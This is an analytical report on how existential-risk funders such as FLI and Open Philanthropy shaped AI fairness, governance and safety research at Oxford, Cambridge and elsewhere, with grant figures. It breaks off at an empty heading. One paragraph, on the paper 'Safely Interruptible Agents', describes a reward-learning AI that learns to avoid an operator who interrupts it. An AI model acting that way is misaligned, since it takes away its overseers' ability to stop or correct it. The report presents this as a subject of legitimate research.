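Programs usually learn by reducing their average error. If a tenth of a speech recognizer's users have a minority accent, those users count for only a tenth of the average, and the program can do well overall while failing them. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore wanted to limit the error of the worst-off group without knowing who belonged to it, since companies often don't record their users' accent or race.

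They could do this because a minority is itself one possible future population. If all the other users left, the minority would be the whole population, and its present error would be the average error. A program that works acceptably on every population within a certain distance of today's must therefore work acceptably for any minority within that distance. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, by a standard measure of how much two populations differ, a distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to cover a minority with share α. This distance is 16 for a group of 20 percent and 81 for a group of 10 percent, so protecting smaller groups means preparing for much larger changes.

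Their simplest example has 90 percent of people at −1 on a line and 10 percent at 1. A program must choose one point, and each person's loss is their distance from it. The program minimizes the average loss by choosing −1, which gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2, for an average of 0.2. If the population shifted until only the minority remained, the average would be 2. A program designed for this shift chooses a point near 0, where everyone's loss is about 1. This roughly halves the minority's current loss and protects the program's owner if the population shifts, but it raises the current average loss about fivefold.

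In practice, the computer ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the largest losses. The team tested this on autocomplete software trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets with the software's help and said how satisfied they were. The team then simulated how the user base would change as dissatisfied people left. For tweets in African-American English, the new training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the software from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The team had assigned the tweets to workers to represent the two groups of users, so the test is weaker evidence of what actual speakers of either dialect would prefer.

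Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also identified a conflict with protecting a program from false data. Engineers often do this by discarding cases that fit badly, which may include members of a small minority. Hashimoto's method concentrates on such cases, so an attacker could exploit it by supplying false ones. The same mathematics can therefore serve both safety and fairness when the population changes, but the two aims can conflict when someone attacks the data. Benjamin Rubinstein's 2015 grant was for studying attacks of this general kind.

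### Other fairness papers with existential-risk money

David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, had an FLI grant for a project on incentives among many AI systems. He co-wrote *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017), which studies an employer who hires repeatedly from several groups and learns about their quality only by hiring. The paper credits FLI alongside European Union and Swiss funding.

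Suppose candidates from group 1 always have a quality of 1, while those from group 2 have a quality of 2 with 40 percent probability and 0 otherwise. Group 2's average is 0.8, so an employer who knows this and wants the best average hires only from group 1. Liu and colleagues thought this unfair to the strong candidates in group 2. Under their rule, the employer picks each group as often as its candidate would be the best, which is 60 percent of the time for group 1 and 40 percent for group 2. Average quality falls from 1 to 0.92. An employer who is still learning about the groups cannot follow the rule exactly, but Liu and colleagues designed a procedure whose average violation per hire shrinks towards zero as the number of hires grows.

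Stefano Ermon of Stanford had another FLI grant, for software that reasons about probabilities. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018), from his group, credits three US government agencies and FLI. It describes a way for a data owner to transform people's records before passing them to another company. The transformed records keep as much useful information as possible while limiting information about a protected attribute to a level the owner sets. Earlier methods required the owner to try many settings to meet the limit. The new method adjusts the settings itself during training, and one run gave more useful records than the best of 25 runs of the older approach. It also worked with 18 groups, defined by age and gender, in a dataset of more than 60,000 patients.

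The same researchers often did fairness work with other funding. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop that Parkes co-chaired, credits the National Science Foundation. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), also from Ermon's group, lists the same government grants as the earlier paper, but Amazon instead of FLI.

Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who had a small FLI grant for work on AI agents that police each other, co-wrote *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017). His support for that paper came from the Alan Turing Institute and from the Leverhulme Trust through Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He credited both again, along with British and European public funds, in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI.

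That leaves four papers with a confirmed link to an existential-risk funder. The purpose given for the first three is the grant's title in the Future of Life Institute's award list.

| Paper | Funder as credited | Grant | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | "FLI-RFP-AI1 program" | Ziebart, $134,247 | "Towards Safer Inductive Learning" |
| Liu and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Probably Parkes, $200,000 | "Mechanism Design for AI Architectures" |
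| *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* | "FLI" | Possibly Ermon, $250,000 | "Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents" |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Open Philanthropy | "Open Philanthropy Project Award" | None given in the paper |

The table is a minimum. Doctoral students with fellowships from Open Philanthropy, for example, may have written other fairness papers.

### How much an acknowledgement proves

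An acknowledgement is good evidence that some of a funder's money supported the people who did the work, but it does not show how much, and all three FLI cases had other funders too. It can also be unclear which grant the money came from. Only Ziebart's group named the 2015 program. Ermon's group wrote just "FLI" in December 2018, after the institute had begun a second round of grants.

An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the funder wanted the research. Rezaei and colleagues published their paper four years after FLI awarded a grant that could last three years at most. Perhaps the money paid for earlier work on the game, or for part of a student's time, and the group later found a new use for what it had learned. The later paper from Ermon's group suggests that his fairness research, at least, did not depend on FLI.

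The three FLI grants in the table total $584,247, or 8.7 percent of the 2015 program, but not all of this was fairness funding. If a tenth of it went to fairness, that would be about $58,000, less than 1 percent of the program. This report therefore classifies these grants as technical safety, unlike the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund later made specifically for fairness.

The same caution applies to later funders. Anyone who searched acknowledgements for fairness research in 2015 but relied on grant titles for later years would find that the range of funded research had narrowed, even if researchers' behaviour had not changed. Open Philanthropy's later award to the Stanford group, for example, helped pay for fairness research in the same way.

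## Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge with mixed mandates

A grant to a research centre is harder to classify than a grant to one computer scientist, because a centre's staff choose many of their subjects after receiving the money. This matters most for centres with mixed mandates, which study both the present effects of AI and the catastrophes it might cause.

In 2015 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge won funding for two new AI centres that shared several people. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most academic subjects, paid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

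### What the Oxford strategic centre promised and produced

The strategic centre's $1.5 million was more than a fifth of the money the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded in 2015. In the project summary, FLI's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Nick Bostrom and his colleagues promised to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, and to test them before the relevant technology was built. They argued that governments had made policy on nuclear fission only after the technology existed, and that this had created catastrophic risks. A safety strategy for superintelligence might take decades to carry out, they argued, so it would be too late to start once the machines were close. The centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", so by this description it did not have a mixed mandate.

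Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford shared the award with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) and CSER's announcement both give the total as £1 million, for "policy and technical research", but neither gives each university's share.

The main appointment at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Miles Brundage, a policy research fellow. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) reports that he built a game-theoretic model of openness in AI and met European Commission officials. FHI also hired Carrick Flynn to manage research projects.

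*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a profile that FLI seems to have extended in 2018, lists three papers from the centre. Bostrom wrote about how openly AI developers should share their code, data, science and safety techniques. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, compared AI with the development of the atomic bomb, including scientists' role in controlling it. He had drafted his report by April 2016, but it came out only in 2022.

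The third paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is technical alignment research. An AI system that learns by trial and error from rewards may learn to avoid an operator who keeps stopping it, because each interruption reduces its reward. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind looked for a way to interrupt certain systems repeatedly without the systems learning from the interruptions. FLI had awarded the grant for a policy centre, and the program's totals count all of it under policy and forecasting. But Armstrong's post belonged to a separate initiative at FHI, so the paper may have cost the centre very little.

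The centre's workshops covered a similar mix of subjects. In May 2016 ten people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California spent a week at FHI working on how to control advanced AI. FHI and CSER also held a four-day workshop on responsible AI development, which covered international governance and surveillance. In February 2017 they held another workshop, on "bad actors". Its confirmed participants came from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and it led to a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

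The policies themselves took longer to develop. Jade Leung, a researcher on the program that grew out of the centre, told FLI in 2018 that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She thought the field needed more basic research first. Her view was reasonable, but the applicants had promised much more three years earlier.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI and the end of FHI

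The strategic centre's most lasting result was probably the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2016 Flynn and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI with eleven members and more than thirty volunteers. Dafoe moved to FHI in 2017 to start its Governance of AI Program, which became GovAI the next year.

Kumar says the program evolved from the strategic centre. In its own history, GovAI names the Yale group and the Oxford program as predecessors, but not the strategic centre. The connection is real, though, since Kumar also lists Flynn's work with Dafoe among the centre's projects.

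GovAI's researchers studied how AI was developing, how companies and governments would compete over it, and how they might cooperate. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI strategy that corrected common misconceptions about China's abilities. This work is close to what is now called frontier AI governance, but the group also studied other subjects. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private companies. In 2020 Toby Shevlane, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in *The Washington Post* about the privacy risks of contact-tracing apps in a pandemic. Carina Prunkl and colleagues studied rules that require AI researchers to consider the broader impact of their work, which is a matter of research conduct.

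Work on discrimination is harder to find. The Future of Humanity Institute published a list of its key papers when it closed, and judging by their titles, none of the nine on AI governance is about discrimination.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his history of the institute where he worked, attributes the move to bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the university's Philosophy Faculty. At the time, GovAI told supporters that the immediate cause was DeepMind's offer of a senior job to Dafoe, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford post. Both explanations can be true, since the rule against Dafoe holding both jobs may have been one of those restrictions.

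The new nonprofit depended on risk-focused donors. The entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, lists three such donors up to July 2022. Open Philanthropy had given almost $3 million (about four-fifths of the total), the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Philosophy Faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and many of its researchers left. Sandberg complains that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg gives the institute's side, and Oxford's public statement thanked the researchers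 without giving a detailed reason for the closure.

FHI's closure is poor evidence that donors lost interest in broad research. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million in 2018, but FHI left a large part of it unspent because it could not hire quickly enough and later could not hire at all. Donors also continued to fund work at Oxford after the closure. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a March 2025 grant of £4,251,555, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, to create a program in technical AI governance. The money should last four years and pays for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty to do technical analysis that could help govern AI, a narrower purpose than FHI's.

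### The two Cambridge centres and who paid for them

CSER opened in 2012, with Jaan Tallinn as a co-founder and Musk as an adviser. Its subjects include climate change, disease, warfare and AI, but its purpose is limited to hazards that threaten extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Discrimination by a lending program would not normally qualify. Apart from its share of the strategic centre, it is unclear how much each donor gave CSER and for what, so its research is of little use for comparing donors.

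The Leverhulme centre is a better example of a mixed mandate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with colleagues there, and the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million for ten years. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes a centre with the safe long-term development of AI "at its core" but a broader remit than CSER's. It would build on the agenda from the San Juan conference and study some near-term problems, such as autonomous weapons.

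The grant was enough for about ten postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. At the exchange rate of the time, it was worth more than twice as much as all 37 of FLI's 2015 awards together. Bostrom led the Oxford part, and Stuart Russell, who had the largest project grant from FLI, led the Berkeley part.

The centre opened in October 2016. In an undated article, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price, the centre's academic director, counted ten projects. He mentioned in the same sentence how to align AI with human values and how to make machine learning systems fair and understandable. Fairness had not been among the examples in the 2015 announcement. It had emerged in much the same way at the Hastings Center's workshops.

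Its projects since then fall on both sides of the usual divide. The table gives a selection, mostly from two of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project lists, *Completed Projects* and *AI: Trust and society*.

| Mainly about | Project | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Present effects | Trust and Transparency | How AI systems reach decisions, and when people can rely on them |
| Present effects | Medical Black Boxes and AI Explainability | What it means to understand a medical AI system |
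| Present effects | Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data and AI | A review of AI ethics and a plan for future research |
| Present effects | Desirable Digitalisation | Designing AI for "just and sustainable futures" |
| Present effects | AI Act Toolkit | Helping developers of high-risk AI follow EU law in a "pro-justice" way |
| Long-run AI | The Value Alignment Problem | Keeping AI from acting against human values by accident |
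| Long-run AI | Horizon-Scanning and Road-Mapping | Possible breakthroughs and their effects on society |
| Long-run AI | Kinds of Intelligence | What general intelligence is in machines, people and animals |
| Long-run AI | Agents and Persons | Whether AI systems could be agents or persons |
| Both | Autonomous Weapons | Prospects for regulation |
| Both | Politics and Democracy | Accountability and representation as AI advances |
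| Both | Policy and Responsible Innovation | How technologists and policymakers can work together |

One strand of this research, which bears directly on accountability, studied software that explains the decisions of other software, for example by scoring how much each fact about a loan applicant mattered, or by working out what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, an entry in a national register of research centres, reports that engineers mostly use these tools inside the company to find faults in their models, and that the people affected by the decisions seldom use them. The explanation a rejected applicant needs may therefore exist but never reach them.

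By 2025, the Leverhulme centre's archive of completed projects included value alignment and horizon-scanning, while its projects on justice were newer. This is weak evidence against the claim that portfolios narrowed, which implies that projects on present effects would end first. It is weak because the archive also includes autonomous weapons and democracy, and because the centre may not have dropped a subject when a project on it finished. Long-run work continued at Cambridge in other forms, including a programme on the future of AI that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2024.

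In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, the Leverhulme centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CSER and the Leverhulme centre were both still operating in summer 2026. The institute's *Our Research* lists "AI-amplified discrimination and injustice" among the Leverhulme centre's subjects, along with consciousness and automated warfare, and describes CSER's purpose as understanding and reducing extreme risks.

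If the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began when the centre opened, the grant ran out in October 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. Finding new funding will be hard for a centre with a mixed mandate, since most other donors want to know which half of the mandate they are paying for.

### How far breadth depended on the donor

The two centres that began in 2015 make an unusually close comparison, because Bostrom and CSER had a hand in both.

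| | Strategic centre | Leverhulme centre |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | Leverhulme Trust |
| Amount | About £1 million | £10 million |
| Length | Up to 3 years | 10 years |
| Stated subject | Long-term impacts of AI and policy responses | Opportunities and challenges of AI, short-term and long-term |
| Work on bias or fairness | None in its listed papers and workshops | Several projects |

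The donors' calls for proposals probably explain part of the difference. FLI preferred work relevant to much more capable AI, which gave applicants a reason to emphasise the distant future. The Leverhulme Trust wanted "bold, disruptive thinking" and did not specify AI or catastrophe as a topic, so an applicant could discuss both superintelligence and drones without weakening the proposal.

FHI's history also suggests that donors influenced what it studied. Until 2016, about 60 percent of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, which the technology writer James Martin had endowed to study the century's large problems. Another 20 percent came from the insurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. FHI did much work outside existential risk in those years. It studied the ethics of using drugs and other methods to improve people's abilities, with European Union money, and it studied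 for Amlin whether insurers relying on the same imperfect disaster models might all fail at once. A Martin School programme at the institute led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk from automation, which belongs under economics.

Some of FHI's staff saw this breadth as a drawback. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and therefore do less relevant work. After Open Philanthropy became its largest donor, he writes, FHI was free to expand in the ways its members thought would make the most difference.

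With less restricted money from a like-minded donor, FHI took on more subjects. It set up a team on biological risks and another on population ethics (how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist), and later started a program on whether digital minds could have moral standing. Its researchers already considered these subjects important for humanity's long-term future. The new subjects did not include present-day discrimination. The choice of subjects therefore reflected the researchers' interests as well as the donor's.

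Adrian Weller, who directed the Leverhulme centre's programme on trust and society, is a smaller example. He used FLI's money for safety work and the Leverhulme Trust's for fairness work, though he may have wanted to do both anyway.

Two other differences make it hard to credit the donor alone. The Leverhulme centre expected most of its researchers to start in 2017, when bias in algorithms was already a prominent subject, while the strategic centre wrote its plan in early 2015. A ten-year grant also leaves time to take up subjects that nobody planned at the start. A risk-focused donor that gave £10 million for ten years with few conditions might also have ended up funding some fairness research.

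The Leverhulme Trust may not have paid for all of the work on justice at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence either. According to the centre, the Mercator Foundation in Germany funded the Desirable Digitalisation project, whose starting points included racial bias in healthcare algorithms. The Trust's core grant gave the centre the staff and reputation to attract such a donor. CSER or FHI would have had more trouble arguing that the project belonged with them.

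### Whether "near-term" and "long-term" are useful categories

All of these comparisons rely on a division between near-term and long-term concerns that some of the researchers involved reject. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme centre, argued that the debate about AI had split into two camps along these lines, and that this was a mistake because the connections between them deserved more attention.

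Some of the connections are technical. A method for seeing how lending software makes decisions might later help people check a much more capable system. Others are political. Lawmakers usually build on what already exists, so the rules and regulators they create for today's AI will shape what they can do about later systems.

Prunkl, who worked at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme centre wrote *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), which the Future of Humanity Institute included among its publications. They argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, how soon the effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. An issue that counts as near-term by one of these measures often counts as long-term by another.

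| Question | A loan program discriminates | An autonomous weapon starts a war by accident | A superintelligence has a badly chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the AI? | Ordinary | Ordinary or somewhat better | Far beyond people |
| How soon? | Already | Possibly soon | Disputed |
| How certain? | Well documented | Uncertain | Very uncertain |
| How extreme? | Serious for the people it affects | Possibly catastrophic | Possibly extinction |

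The loan program is near-term by every question. The weapon is near-term by the first two questions but belongs with the superintelligence by the last. Superintelligence would also literally be a near-term problem for anyone who expects it within a few years, but people don't generally use the phrase that way.

The Leverhulme centre's project on autonomous weapons is hard to classify. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh gave autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term challenge, but the centre's description of the project begins with a different reason for concern, that military demand is a strong incentive to develop high-level AI. The project would fall under present effects by the first description and under long-run AI by the second, although the research might be the same.

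The best reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a policy can be good in the short run and bad in the long run, so the time horizon changes how we should judge the policy as well as how we label it. For example, Bostrom concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, one of the strategic centre's main papers, that greater openness would probably be mostly beneficial in the short term. He found the longer-term effects more complicated, and judging them could depend on whether one wants to help people alive now or gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live.

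If a company published the code of its best AI system, students, small firms and outside auditors would benefit almost at once. But publication would also help the company's rivals catch up, and in a close race each competitor has a reason to spend less time on safety. A researcher who considers only the benefits will favour publication, while one who worries mainly about the race may oppose it. The Leverhulme centre tried, roughly, to get such researchers to work in the same building. Treating both concerns as parts of one subject gives them a reason to do so, though the conflict remains.

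The connections also do not settle which work a donor should fund. Sandberg writes that FHI's members accepted that many worthy topics were best left to others, and tried to focus on those where they could add the most. They moved away from the ethics of human enhancement around 2010, while academic and public interest in it was still strong, because they thought AI and other catastrophic risks mattered more. A donor can agree that fairness and alignment share methods and still decide that an extra pound does more good in alignment. Using Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions, such a donor could describe a narrow program more precisely, as one about extreme effects of very capable systems, however uncertain those effects are.

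People who study discrimination should worry if a risk-focused donor funds their work only as practice for a later problem, because the donor then has a reason to stop once the practice is no longer useful.

GovAI accepts much of the Cambridge argument but still sets priorities. Its staff believe that the governance solutions to many AI risks are "intertwined", and they support some research on inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies. They focus mainly on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security.

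## Open Philanthropy: from the 2015 grants to its own AI program

Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor, became the largest donor in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said it was turning its programs into funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In September 2026, Semafor reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

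Open Philanthropy is a good test of the claim that grant portfolios narrowed, because it helped fund the 2015 program and then designed its own.

### The 2015 cause report and the first grant

In their 2015 overview of AI risk, Open Philanthropy's staff at GiveWell included law, ethics, economics and policy among the subjects a donor could fund. They wrote at length about losing control of advanced AI and more briefly about threats to peace, security and privacy, such as a government using machine learning to analyse surveillance data. They thought these threats might be as important as loss of control. They had "not examined closely" social issues such as unemployment and the legal and moral standing of advanced AI.

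Two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested specific research areas for the report, all in computer science. They wanted systems that learn people's values, estimate their own uncertainty, make decisions people can understand, cope with new situations and have better user interfaces. For legal topics, the report relied on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) list.

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in March 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Howie Lempel, the officer responsible for catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, he and his colleagues told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy ultimately contributed $1,186,000, about 18 percent of the money FLI awarded.

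The staff wanted more good projects to get funding, and they also wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to succeed. They feared that talented researchers might lose interest in AI safety if FLI turned them down. They welcomed the variety of the proposals because it was too early to know which research would matter once AI became dangerous. With low confidence, they favoured work on transparency, robustness to new contexts, calibrated uncertainty and general forecasting.

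Open Philanthropy therefore valued breadth partly as a hedge against what it did not know. A donor with this motive will probably narrow its portfolio as it learns more, even if its aims stay the same.

Personal ties may also have mattered. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser and a friend of several staff, and that staff had friends or former colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. It mentioned no comparable ties to law schools. Staff could probably judge work better when it came from circles they knew.

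### The review of the 2015 program

Open Philanthropy reviewed the program in 2017, about a year and a half after the projects began. It reported that Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and staff believed that those ten would have failed without him. Four of them eventually won grants, and the other six either lost at the final stage or withdrew. Staff withheld most project names to protect the projects' reputations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei's influence made the program more technical.

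About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the funding bar when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its contribution comes to roughly $148,000 for each of the eight, close to the program's average excluding Bostrom's centre. FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

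The review also divided many of the 37 grants into groups.

| Group | Grants | Staff's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety research grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably needed this program |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them itself, and some might have happened anyway |
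| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both |

Ten of the 2015 grants could plausibly count as policy and strategy projects: four for policy and forecasting, and two each for law, research conduct and economics. The six that Open Philanthropy's staff meant may be the ones for law, conduct and economics, which went to Asaro, Roff, Wallach, Wooldridge, Webb and Vardi. The staff are unlikely to have meant Katja Grace's forecasting project or Bostrom's institute, because Open Philanthropy had supported the first directly in 2016 and the second in 2017. Grace and Bostrom also had close ties to effective altruism, and probably belong in that group of eight. If this guess is right, the staff doubted almost exactly the projects that made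 the program broad.

Even so, the judgment is weak evidence of the funder's motives. Staff had looked only briefly at the six projects and had low confidence in their view. They were also judging whether the grants helped AI safety research to grow and whether the work needed this money. Roff, for instance, could give diplomats a useful account of human control over weapons without bringing anyone into AI safety research. The review does show a preference, since this was the only group that staff said they would probably have declined to fund, but it does not show that they thought law unimportant.

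Open Philanthropy's next big legal grant makes that reading even less likely. In May 2017, a month after the review, it recommended $1,536,222 for the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Two of the school's professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, planned to hire two fellows for three years to study the governance of advanced AI. The grant was six times what FLI had awarded for law and accountability in 2015, and more than twice FLI's total for law, research conduct and economics.

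The concern in the review about old work relabelled as safety applied more to technical research than to law. Staff wanted an attempt "to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". A funder that applies this test strictly will reject relabelled computer science, but it will also reject most of the work through which the 2015 program ended up paying for fairness papers, so it can reduce fairness research without intending to.

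### A program defined by the size of the effect

By late 2020, Open Philanthropy had written down what it wanted from law and policy. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. Within this field, the funder focuses on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and most of all on preventing catastrophes from such software.

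This limit is on a project's expected effects, so in principle it excludes no subject. Grantees need not be interested in transformative AI, and much of their work can deal with immediate problems, as long as the funder thinks it has a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. A study of who pays when today's software causes harm could qualify. So could a study of biased lending software, but its author would have to persuade the funder that the results matter for transformative AI.

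Open Philanthropy also explained why it was slow to back particular laws. Strict rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. It illustrated the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million.

| | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
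|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that cannot backfire | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that might backfire | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants are equally likely to do good, but the risk of harm halves the value of the second. The funder had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment. It therefore preferred to pay for research, training and advice rather than campaigns for a particular law, so that the choice of law could wait until people knew more.

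Open Philanthropy had been cautious about campaigns before. When it gave FLI a further $100,000 in 2016, its staff doubted that FLI's planned campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons would change much.

The 2020 account lists 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance. Thirteen went to organisations or researchers concerned with national security and foreign policy, including the RAND Corporation and the Wilson Center. The largest of these, about $55 million in 2019, launched Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers on subjects such as great-power competition. UCLA is the only law school named on the list. The grantee whose work is closest to present-day civil rights is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which received a grant in 2016.

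### Where the later money went

The sums have since grown. Coefficient Giving's 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals may not include all its governance grants.

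The table below groups some of its grants by the subject categories used for the 2015 program. "By 2025" means the funder made the grant under its old name, so no later than November 2025.

| Subject category | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | 2026 | $160 million |
| Technical safety | Redwood Research, for two years | 2026 | Over $70 million |
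| Technical safety | Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety | 2026 | $10 million |
| Policy and forecasting | Epoch AI, for three years | 2026 | $68 million |
| Policy and forecasting | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | About $55 million |
| Policy and forecasting | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 |
| Policy and forecasting | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | March 2025 | $5,423,018 |
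| Policy and forecasting | Center for Responsible Innovation | By 2025 | $3,000,000 |
| Policy and forecasting | Tony Blair Institute | By 2025 | $636,000 |
| Law and accountability | UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 |
| Law and accountability | Vista Institute for AI Policy | By 2025 | $846,265 |
| Law and accountability | Legal Priorities Project, general support | June 2023 | $170,000 |
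| Law and accountability | Legal Priorities Project, summer fellowship | By 2025 | $75,000 |
| Law and accountability | Touro University, for Gabriel Weil's research | By 2025 | $19,783 |
| Education | ERA, for fellowships and a conference | 2025 | $2,344,072 |
| Education | Pivotal Research, for fellowships | By 2025 | $866,446 |
| Education | MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors | By 2025 | $709,567 |
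| Education | University of Pavia, for a course | February 2023 | $23,245 |

The five legal grants total $2,647,270, about ten times what FLI awarded for law and accountability in 2015. The grant to Resolution is sixty times larger than all five together. Law received 3.8 percent of the 2015 money, while these five grants, spread over about eight years, equal about 0.5 percent of the $519 million that the funder committed in 2024 and 2025. Law's true share is higher, because the table is only a selection and some grants to policy institutes also pay for legal work.

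This suggests that spending on law rose while its share of the portfolio fell. That could happen without the funder losing interest. Alignment researchers need computers and salaries that can compete with those of AI companies, and the 2026 update encourages grantees to ask for more of both. Legal scholars can work with much less money, so law's share of spending is smaller than its share of the people supported.

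Grants to policy institutes extend the portfolio beyond technical work, but these institutes also work on subjects close to frontier AI. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes its grantee as a think tank on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. Jakob Mökander's project at the Tony Blair Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded for two years, was more general, with planned papers, discussions and briefings on AI governance.

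In 2015, FLI's education money went to a rationality program and to workshops for researchers, and students had few fellowships to apply for. Fellowships later became a separate route into the field. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists a 2025 grant for two research programs on reducing risks from advanced AI.

Titles can mislead in this portfolio too. Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota — Legal Automation Benchmark* records a $74,132 grant in June 2024 for a test of language models. The test uses law to measure what AI can do, so the grant fits better under policy and forecasting than under law and accountability. The Pavia course has "Law, Ethics, and AI" in its title, but its full name in Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development* ends with "Alignment and Normative Risk". Open Philanthropy funded the course to bring more people into work on global catastrophic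 risks.

### How the legal questions changed

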